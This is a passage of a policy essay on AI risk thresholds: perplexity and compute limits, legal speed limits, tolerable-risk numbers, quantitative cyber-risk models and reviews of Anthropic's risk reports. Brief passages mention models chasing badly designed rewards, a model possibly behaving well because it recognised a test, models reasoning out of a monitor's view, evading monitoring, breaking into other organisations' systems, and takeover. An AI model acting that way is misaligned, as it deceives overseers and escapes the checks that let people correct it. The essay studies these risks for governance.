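Larsen and colleagues accept that later training alone might turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They answer that this makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, and that companies could add further limits after agreeing on the first.

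**Gaming.** A developer can manipulate a model's perplexity so that the model looks less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler changes, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once, could be honest design choices, and it may be unclear whether they count as cheating. Kaplan adds that such manipulation costs a company nothing, since no customer pays for low pretraining loss. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

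Larsen and colleagues reply that competent auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They expect the worst abuses to be discovered and the standard to improve with each revision. That is plausible, but a fixed number is attractive partly because enforcing it doesn't depend on expert judgment. That advantage is lost if an auditor has to read the training code to decide whether a perplexity of 12 is genuine. Pachocki's post does not specify who would make that judgment.

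**Side effects.** Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence that stronger pretraining is safer, he cites an automated audit of four Claude models post-trained in the same period. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

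Kaplan acknowledges that four models from one company are weak evidence. The largest was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. OpenAI, which has the opposite concern, found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors improve too. The published figures do not show which danger is greater.

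Larsen and colleagues worry about a different side effect, that unused improvements will pile up if a limit stops companies from using better algorithms but not from discovering them. Someone could steal these improvements, or a company could use them all at once when the limit is relaxed. They still support the proposal because a delay gives more time for safety work, which makes it worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good. They would prefer a version that also restricts research on pretraining algorithms.

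Kaplan suggests keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved. This would be harder to game than loss alone, but also harder to apply, because someone has to decide what to do when one measure crosses its limit and the others do not.

### Speed limits in law

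In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he thinks companies must slow down. His early outline of American legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing their own more capable successors), and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole.

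California is considering a similar approach. In November 2026, the Governor announced recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its successor "without human input".

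A company could easily avoid a trigger with that wording by letting AI do nearly all the work and having one engineer approve the result. Lawmakers would have to set the limit earlier, at some measurable degree of automation, but that degree is hard to judge. In February, Anthropic reported that its own evaluators struggled to say whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and they know its models and research teams better than any inspector could. Anthropic's later wording, which refers to AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, is more precise. But a regulator could confirm that pace only by observing it for a while, by which time the acceleration would already have happened.

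A limit on inputs avoids this delay. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on and that still works when companies relabel their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exempt some work so that companies can use the remaining computing power for safety and for serving customers. When in doubt, they would rather count a harmless activity than miss a relevant one. Such a rule would be crude, but unlike a limit on a single training run, it would also cover the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

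### The case for a number that nobody has to argue about

Despite these faults, a fixed trigger can do some things that a judgment about risk cannot, such as act early. California's legislature set criteria for the state's technology department to use when it recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53. The criteria, given in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, favour definitions that a developer can apply before training starts, that are simple, and that others can verify. A compute threshold is clearly simple and can clearly be applied before training. A capability test cannot be applied that early, because there is no model to test yet. A perplexity limit falls in between, since researchers can forecast loss before training but can only measure it once training is under way.

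A trigger also lets lawmakers act before they understand the risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the dilemma that rules made too soon may lock in ineffective policies, while rules made too late may leave society exposed. SB 53 addresses this by requiring companies to produce evidence that can inform later rules. For that purpose, the threshold only has to cover the companies whose evidence is worth having, even if it doesn't mark the point where danger begins. If it covers a harmless developer by mistake, that developer has to do some paperwork. The mistake would matter far more if crossing the threshold meant halting a project worth billions of dollars.

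The argument from commercial pressure is the most important of the three. When a model is finished and a competitor has just released a better one, everyone in the company has a reason to believe that an ambiguous test result is reassuring. A count of operations leaves less to interpret. The pressure remains, and a developer can plan a training run that ends at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, but it has to do so before anyone knows how the model will turn out.

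This protection depends on who can change the number. Anthropic was able to revise its thresholds within weeks. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new law, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states. In California only the legislature can change the definition. The technology department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, with more due every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. A yearly review by someone other than the developers is probably frequent enough to keep a compute threshold useful for deciding which developers to examine. It would be too slow for a limit on the models themselves if a year of better algorithms can cut the computation they need by two thirds.

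## AI rules written as tolerable-risk numbers

AI companies can also limit risk directly, and an international agreement has allowed this since May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets a company define these thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The company must explain how it decided on a threshold, and it must not develop or release the model if it cannot keep the risk below that threshold.

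Governments made a similar promise when 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still described most thresholds as qualitative or based on capabilities. One common phrase, "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, refers to a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

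### How far companies state numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity or documented how it had set a tolerance.

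Some companies defined severe harm. xAI's definition was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI's was thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But a company using either definition could accept a yearly chance of such harm of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million without contradicting its framework. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and attached no criteria for acceptable risk to them. No company set a numerical target for its safeguards, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed.

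The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. They work for SaferAI, which helped write one of the frameworks, and they judged only what the companies had written down. Their assessment also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. The finding that the frameworks contain no probabilities does not depend on the scoring, since anyone can check it by reading them.

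Many companies avoid stating a total by using "marginal risk", the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that their baselines differ. Suppose an attack that kills 50 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and one company's model doubles that chance. A rival that releases a model equally useful to attackers can include the first model in its baseline and say that its own adds almost nothing. Once both models are on sale, the first company can say the same about its model, although the attack is still twice as likely as it was before either release.

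### What experts wanted in 2024

In autumn 2024, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from government, business, academia and civil society how much they agreed with 98 statements. The 166 participants rated their agreement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about risk thresholds | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| Companies should examine a system further before release if it exceeds one | 1.49 |
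| Companies may play down risks to stay below them | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating the risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| They should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| They should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding one should lead to a strict decision, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |

The experts wanted companies to take risk numbers into account, but had no clear view on whether those numbers should determine the decision. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to doubts about the estimates. The experts favoured an arrangement much like the British one for industrial hazards, with an upper limit, a lower level at which risk is broadly acceptable, and the ALARP duty in between.

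They agreed less on where the numbers should come from. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each got mild support (around 0.6). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and preferred panels that also include governments, academics and the people affected (1.08).

Many of the experts belonged to an OECD network, and the survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. That omission may have suggested to the experts that thresholds were a good idea, so the results are better evidence of what kind of threshold they preferred than of how much they wanted one.

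### One percent a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes four ways the US government could slow AI development. The fourth, which the group considers the best in principle, is a limit on risk, such as a rule that each company must cause less than 1 percent existential risk per month. Existential risk here means the risk of an irreversible AI takeover, which could lead to human extinction. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates.

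The group reaches the 1 percent from four assumptions, which it offers only as an example:

1. At full speed, companies need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
2. The chance of an irreversible takeover during that time is 75 percent.
3. Regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.
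4. Three companies are at the frontier, which makes 3 × 18 = 54 company-months.

If each company-month carries a 1 percent risk, the chance of getting through all 54 is 0.99^54, or 58 percent. The total risk is therefore 42 percent, close to the 40 percent in the third assumption.

This total depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. It would last 18 months with companies working at full speed, but a cap works partly by slowing them down. If the period stretched to 30 months, the same 1 percent would add up to 60 percent. The total also depends on how far the companies' risks overlap. If all three companies' systems shared the same flaw and could only fail together, the total over 18 months would be 17 percent.

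The AI Futures Project itself calls the cap "enormously high". It compares the cap with a US Federal Aviation Administration limit that concerns the loss of one aircraft. Under that limit, failures that prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely may have a probability of at most 10^-9, or 1 in a billion, per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1 percent a month is roughly 1.4 × 10^-5 per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit.

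PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year. If three companies each posed a 1 percent risk a month, the combined risk would be about 30 percent a year, 30 million times as high.

Russell's number is a judgment about what people would accept, whereas the AI Futures Project starts from what it thinks the United States could achieve on its own. The project would tighten its 1 percent cap if China introduced similar rules and relax it if China sped up. A regulator who adopted that cap would therefore be choosing what seemed the least bad option, and could not honestly present it to the public as a tolerable risk.

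### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. The danger at any moment is a monthly rate:

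**hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)**

State hazard comes from operating a model of a given strength and lasts as long as the model is in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model and depends on the size of the step. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard of every later model. A rate can be greater than 1 because the chance of catastrophe within a month at a constant rate λ is 1 − e^(−λ), which is always below 1.

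Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that without regulation half of it goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. His ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. He then works out how much time the developer needs to meet it:

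1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months.
4. The available time is 18 months plus the permitted delay of 12, or 30 months. If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the 17.2 months would become 30.

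No rule can satisfy both promises if productivity is below 0.57. A workable plan needs higher productivity than that, because Step 3 leaves no computing power for building better models. In Gan's plan, the developer does only safety research for the first 12 months and then follows its original development path a year late. By then computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

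| Productivity of safety research that the regulator can count on, relative to Gan's assumption | Can both promises be kept? | Loss to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.57 | No | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% of the value of services |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months. The cheaper plan in the last row also leaves a risk of about 8 percent.

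The plan therefore depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. Gan derived his value for it from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so his results follow from that guess and do not test it. A much lower starting risk would not change the productivity limits, because he would lower the ceiling in proportion. It would do more damage to the plan if safety research on early models helped less with later ones. If half the knowledge became useless along the way, safety research would need to be more productive than he assumes. Gan also assumes that developers obey, that someone can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts.

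Any monthly cap lets risk accumulate. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or 77 percent, slightly more than with no regulation. The chance is much lower under Gan's plan because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. He notes that a cumulative hazard budget would limit the total directly. That would be the better rule, because a company can comply with a monthly cap by taking the same dangerous step more slowly, without making it any safer.

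Gan also compares the ceiling with rules that fix how companies use their computing power. If safety research proves less productive than expected, a ceiling causes longer delays, while under fixed shares the timetable stays the same and the risk rises. If safety research achieved nothing, one rule that slows development would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would stay in use for longer.

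### Fifty deaths under industrial criteria

Legislators have mostly dealt with smaller disasters than an AI takeover. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly. The final law does not specify how probable an incident has to be before the risk is "material".

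The criteria for chemical plants could fill that gap. For accidents with 50 deaths, the British limit is 1 in 5,000 a year, and the old Dutch guide value is 1 in 2.5 million. Suppose assessors put the chance that a model contributes to an incident with 50 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year. That risk would be one-twentieth of the British limit but 25 times the Dutch value.

A regulator that borrowed a number from industry would thus still have most of the decision to make. It would also have to decide whether an incident with 50 injured counts the same as one with 50 dead. SB 53 covers attacks in which a model gave expert help, whereas the industrial criteria concern accidents at one site. Part of the risk of an attack exists without AI, so the regulator would have to decide whether the limit applies to the whole risk or only to the part the model adds.

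The Dutch line doesn't help with the largest disasters. Extended to 8 billion deaths, it would set the maximum tolerable frequency at about 1.6 × 10^-23 a year. As with the physicist's 10^-40, no safety argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

### Model, company or industry

A yearly limit also has to specify the unit it applies to, such as a model or a company. The table assumes that four companies each have five frontier models in use, and that every unit is exactly at the limit for incidents with 50 deaths.

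| The limit applies to each | Expected interval between incidents, British criterion | Expected interval, Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 250 years | 125,000 years |
| Company | 1,250 years | 625,000 years |
| Industry | 5,000 years | 2.5 million years |

Other industries mostly set risk limits per small unit of activity. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, nuclear operators in the United States must keep the chance of core damage below 10^-4 and that of a large radioactive release below 10^-6, both per reactor-year. If 100 reactors operated at the core-damage limit, one would suffer core damage about once a century. Aviation limits risk per flight-hour, so a fleet that flies twice as much is allowed twice as many accidents. This is reasonable where more flights benefit more passengers and one crash does not cause the next.

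A limit for each model is harder to defend. A company could release five specialised models instead of one general model and claim five allowances, much as a chemical company can divide a site into several plants. A single model also runs as many copies at once, all with the same flaws, so its failure would be more like a defect that affects a whole fleet of aircraft on the same day than the loss of one aircraft.

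The AI Futures Project applies its cap to each company, which covers models used only internally and identifies someone to hold responsible. However, the total risk grows with every new competitor. If six companies instead of three each posed a risk of 1 percent a month, the total risk over 18 months would be 66 percent.

The industry's total risk is what matters to the public, so a regulator should set that total first and then divide it among the companies. The division would cause disputes like those in Flanders, where early developments use up the risk allowed under the group risk line. Equal shares would shrink whenever a new company arrived, and shares based on current risk would reward the companies that had been least careful. These disputes would at least be over shares of an agreed total. If the regulator set only a limit for each company, nobody would have decided how much total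 risk was acceptable.

### What numbers are good for

Every safety rule tolerates some risk, even if it contains no number. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that names no tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders can hardly examine it. People can compare a published number with the limit for a dam or an aircraft, and they notice when someone loosens it. They can debate the AI Futures Project's figure of 1 percent a month only because the project published it.

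A risk number also lets a regulator compare dangers that have no capability test in common. A model that helps with a cyberattack and one that escapes its operators' control may need different tests, but a regulator can add up the expected deaths from both. A limit on risk also gives companies more freedom than a limit on computing power. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies might agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because this would lower each company's estimated risk.

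The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD held an expert workshop on thresholds at the AI Action Summit. OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that participants pointed out how hard it is to set numbers like aviation's for AI, which is new, changes constantly, has many uses and offers little data on past incidents. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. That precedent shows that a society can discuss a number early, but the risk of a reactor was easier to calculate because a reactor has one main purpose and a limited set of ways to fail.

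### Rewards for low estimates

Under a cap on estimated risk, a company gains from any argument that lowers its estimate, even an unsound one. This was among the survey participants' strongest worries. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors and admits that it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this. It also fears that a government could use the assessments against a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased.

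Its remedy is to use several independent assessors, but averaging their estimates offers limited protection. If three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.5, 1 and 2 percent, the average is about 1.2 percent and the company exceeds the cap. If the company can get the most pessimistic assessor replaced by one who estimates 0.5 percent, the average falls to about 0.7 percent and the company passes. The regulator would therefore have to appoint and pay the assessors, and publish each estimate separately.

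Capability thresholds have the same weakness, because a company can test its model half-heartedly. But another evaluator can repeat a test and get a better result, while there may be no experiment that would settle a disagreement between two assessors about the chance of a takeover. The objection is therefore stronger against using risk numbers as a strict condition for release than against using them as a reason to look more closely. The survey participants made roughly the same distinction.

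### Benefits and unlimited losses

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two close family members, and no sensible passenger would agree to it. If the taxi were taking a dying child to hospital, the same 1 percent might be worth it. A cap on risk alone would allow both jumps or forbid both, because it leaves out the benefit.

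Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's advantages against its possible harm. Regulators could do the same for AI. Gan's model gives an idea of the comparison, because he reports the loss to customers next to the remaining risk. He does not convert one into the other, so someone would still have to decide how much service is worth giving up for each percentage point of reduction in risk.

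For extinction, even this comparison may fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. Multiplying any nonzero probability by an infinite loss gives an infinite risk, as in van Dantzig's formula for a polder that is lost for good. A regulator can avoid this problem by limiting the probability directly, as the AI Futures Project does, but then deaths are no longer a common measure for all hazards. A 1 in a million chance of killing everyone alive is about 8,000 expected deaths, and few people would consider that equivalent to 8,000 deaths in separate accidents. Extinction therefore needs its own limit, and the survey participants also wanted different thresholds for different kinds of harm.

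### Who may set the number

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and AI safety organisations are deciding how much risk society should bear, which they consider a matter for democratic debate. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, comparable to the risks of everyday life. But he thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with calculating the risk, and society must judge whether to accept it.

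The criticism applies to the 1 percent cap, because a small research group chose it as an example and most of the people who would bear the risk have never heard of it. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet the risk thresholds that already apply to other defence systems, and they argue that technologists have been able to set their own because there are no agreed thresholds. The criticism is therefore not an argument against numerical limits in general.

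A number can also hide a political choice. Participants in the summit workshop acknowledged that every threshold involves value judgments, and OECD.AI notes that stating a risk as a probability can conceal how much it involves them. A legislature can reduce this danger by voting on the number itself and publishing its reasons, including the benefits it expected and the alternatives it rejected. The Dutch parliament can do this for floods because the people behind the dikes are also its voters. A vote in the United States on the tolerable risk of an AI takeover would leave out most of the people at risk.

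## Estimating AI risk well enough to enforce a limit

Nobody can yet show whether a company is above or below a limit on the risk of the worst AI disasters. Showing this may become possible for some kinds of AI-assisted crime, because the attacks are frequent and analysts can check their risk estimates against the victims' losses.

### From a scenario to a number

Analysts estimate AI risk much as dam engineers estimate the chance of a failure: they split one way the harm could happen into steps and multiply the chances of the steps. For attacks that criminals repeat, the result is an expected loss:

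**yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 40 companies a year. To succeed, a group has to enter the network (a 20 percent chance), take control of it (50 percent), avoid detection (50 percent) and lock the files (40 percent). The chance of completing all four steps is 2 percent, so 40 of the 2,000 attacks succeed each year. If each successful attack causes a $1 million loss, the total is $40 million a year.

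Now suppose AI attracts ten more groups, lets each group attack 60 companies, raises the four chances to 30, 60, 50 and 50 percent, and raises the damage to $1.2 million. The loss rises to $194 million, almost five times as much, although no input rose by more than half.

The inputs to a risk model come from records of past attacks, tests of AI models and experts' judgment. Touzet and colleagues stress that a test score is an input to the risk model, not its output. Someone still has to judge how much an AI model that solves a given hacking puzzle would help a criminal.

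### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, took this method from start to finish:

1. They combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine realistic scenarios. These range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state hackers who steal secrets.
2. They split each attack into steps with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 hacking tactics.
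3. They estimated the losses without useful AI from police, government, industry and media figures. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario.
4. They chose two tests to represent an AI model's ability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.
5. For ransomware attacks on small companies, they asked nine experts what each input would be if AI could solve a given task and all easier ones. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.
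6. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The output is a distribution of yearly losses.

The ransomware scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

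The AI models of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Neither test measures how well a model deceives people, so that increase is among those with the least direct evidence.

Human experts and Claude both estimated the ransomware scenario, and the gap between their estimates shows how uncertain the results are. The humans expected an increase in losses that was in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's. Their estimates of the chance that each step succeeds differed by only 6 percent on average, but Claude's figures for the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage were up to 70 percent lower. These three figures are multiplied together, so if all of them were 70 percent lower, the total would be about 37 times lower.

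The humans' average was also above the middle half of their simulated results because a minority of very high values pulled it up. Suppose eight experts expect a loss of $100 million and a ninth expects $5 billion. The average is $644 million and the median is $100 million, so a company facing a limit of $500 million would fail if the regulator used the average and pass if it used the median. If the regulator used the average, replacing the ninth expert could also change the result.

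Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the losses. Claude's reasoning was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower than the original ones, which lowered the average for no good reason.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A regulator would face further problems even with better numbers. The model assumes attackers have full use of the AI, so it does not measure how much a company's safeguards help. It estimates the effect of all AI at a given level of ability, not one company's share. An average yearly loss also does not give the chance that a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses, the kind of incident California's law addresses.

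They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, and the exercise succeeded in this. It showed that people who want a better estimate of the risk should find out how many criminals would use AI, and how often, before refining their estimates of the chance that each step of an attack works.

### Bands instead of exact figures

Nuclear engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and power supplies. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this does not work for AI because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates and can fail in ways its designers did not think of. The paper compares a neural network to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

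Their method replaces the list of parts with a list of the system's features: what it can do, what it knows, which tools and access it has, and which areas of life it could affect. Assessors trace how each feature could lead to harm and work backwards from each kind of harm to its possible causes. They then estimate each harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

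Bands reflect the uncertainty better than exact figures when there is so little data, but they limit what a regulator can enforce. If an assessor puts the yearly chance of an incident with 50 deaths between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the British industrial limit of 1 in 5,000 falls inside that band, and the regulator can't tell whether the company exceeds it. A band from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million would show that the company meets the limit, provided a second assessor chose the same band. The teams that analysed the ammonia plant had decades of data, and their estimates still often differed by more than the width of a band.

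*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 paper, lists several unresolved questions, including how to validate a risk model, how to tell whether its scenarios cover enough of the danger, how to keep track of assumptions, and who should maintain the models. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts have not agreed on what qualifies. A regulator would therefore have trouble proving that a company had used the wrong method.

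*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* separates problems that science has not solved from those where people know what to do but don't do it. It notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company needs no new science to make such a list, and every later step of the risk estimate depends on it.

### What Anthropic puts into words

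The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's regular *Risk Report* covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, most of which it rates in words. For example, it rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely", and says that if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

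To hold a company to such claims, a regulator would have to define their terms. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent and "somewhat likely" means 80 percent, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.2 percent. If they mean 5 and 60 percent, which are also reasonable readings, the chance is at most 2 percent.

The change since February is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August because its models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The ratings don't show whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

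Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a number, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but it describes a capability rather than a level of risk. The company judged that its models had not reached it, but was less confident of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company had also changed its threshold for novel weapons, from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic reported that its models might give attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

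An analyst who estimates how often people get past a filter will usually assume that the filter is on, so the estimate will leave out the kind of failure in that headline. Dutch engineers count the chance that a lock's operators forget to close it, and an AI risk model should likewise include the chance that the filter is off.

An argument in words can still be useful. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, much like those for dams. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that most safety cases for AI argue that a finished model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft safety depends on careful choices throughout the design, not only on test results. Anthropic's report partly meets this objection because it also examines how the company trained the models. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but this is weak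 evidence because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

### What the reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of these reports, and it has mostly accepted the conclusion while doubting the support for it.

METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research.

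The review of the August misalignment section was less extensive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

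In August's case, on automated research, METR had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagrees about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which it says the models could plausibly have crossed already. Two groups of specialists with extensive inside information therefore agreed that the risk was low but did not settle whether a model had passed a fixed threshold.

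### Estimates of an AI takeover

Informed people differ far more about a loss of control over future AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people worried about AI and sceptics to study the question together for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither median had moved much. The organisers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be in a random sample of experts, and both estimates predate today's models. The AI Futures Project's example starts from 75 percent for development at full speed.

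Averaging two estimates this far apart hides the disagreement without resolving it. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities of very different size, is 1.5 percent. A regulator who averages assessors' estimates, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would have to choose between the two, and that choice alone could decide whether a company passes.

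People also disagree about Anthropic in particular. Campaigners released a statement on the severe risks of its AI development the day before the company's shares went on sale in November 2026. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which was written for the organisation that led the statement. It does not directly contradict the "low" rating, which covers the models Anthropic had in the summer rather than where its development is heading.

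### Who would do the estimating

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Their tasks would include checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and examining how it trains its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

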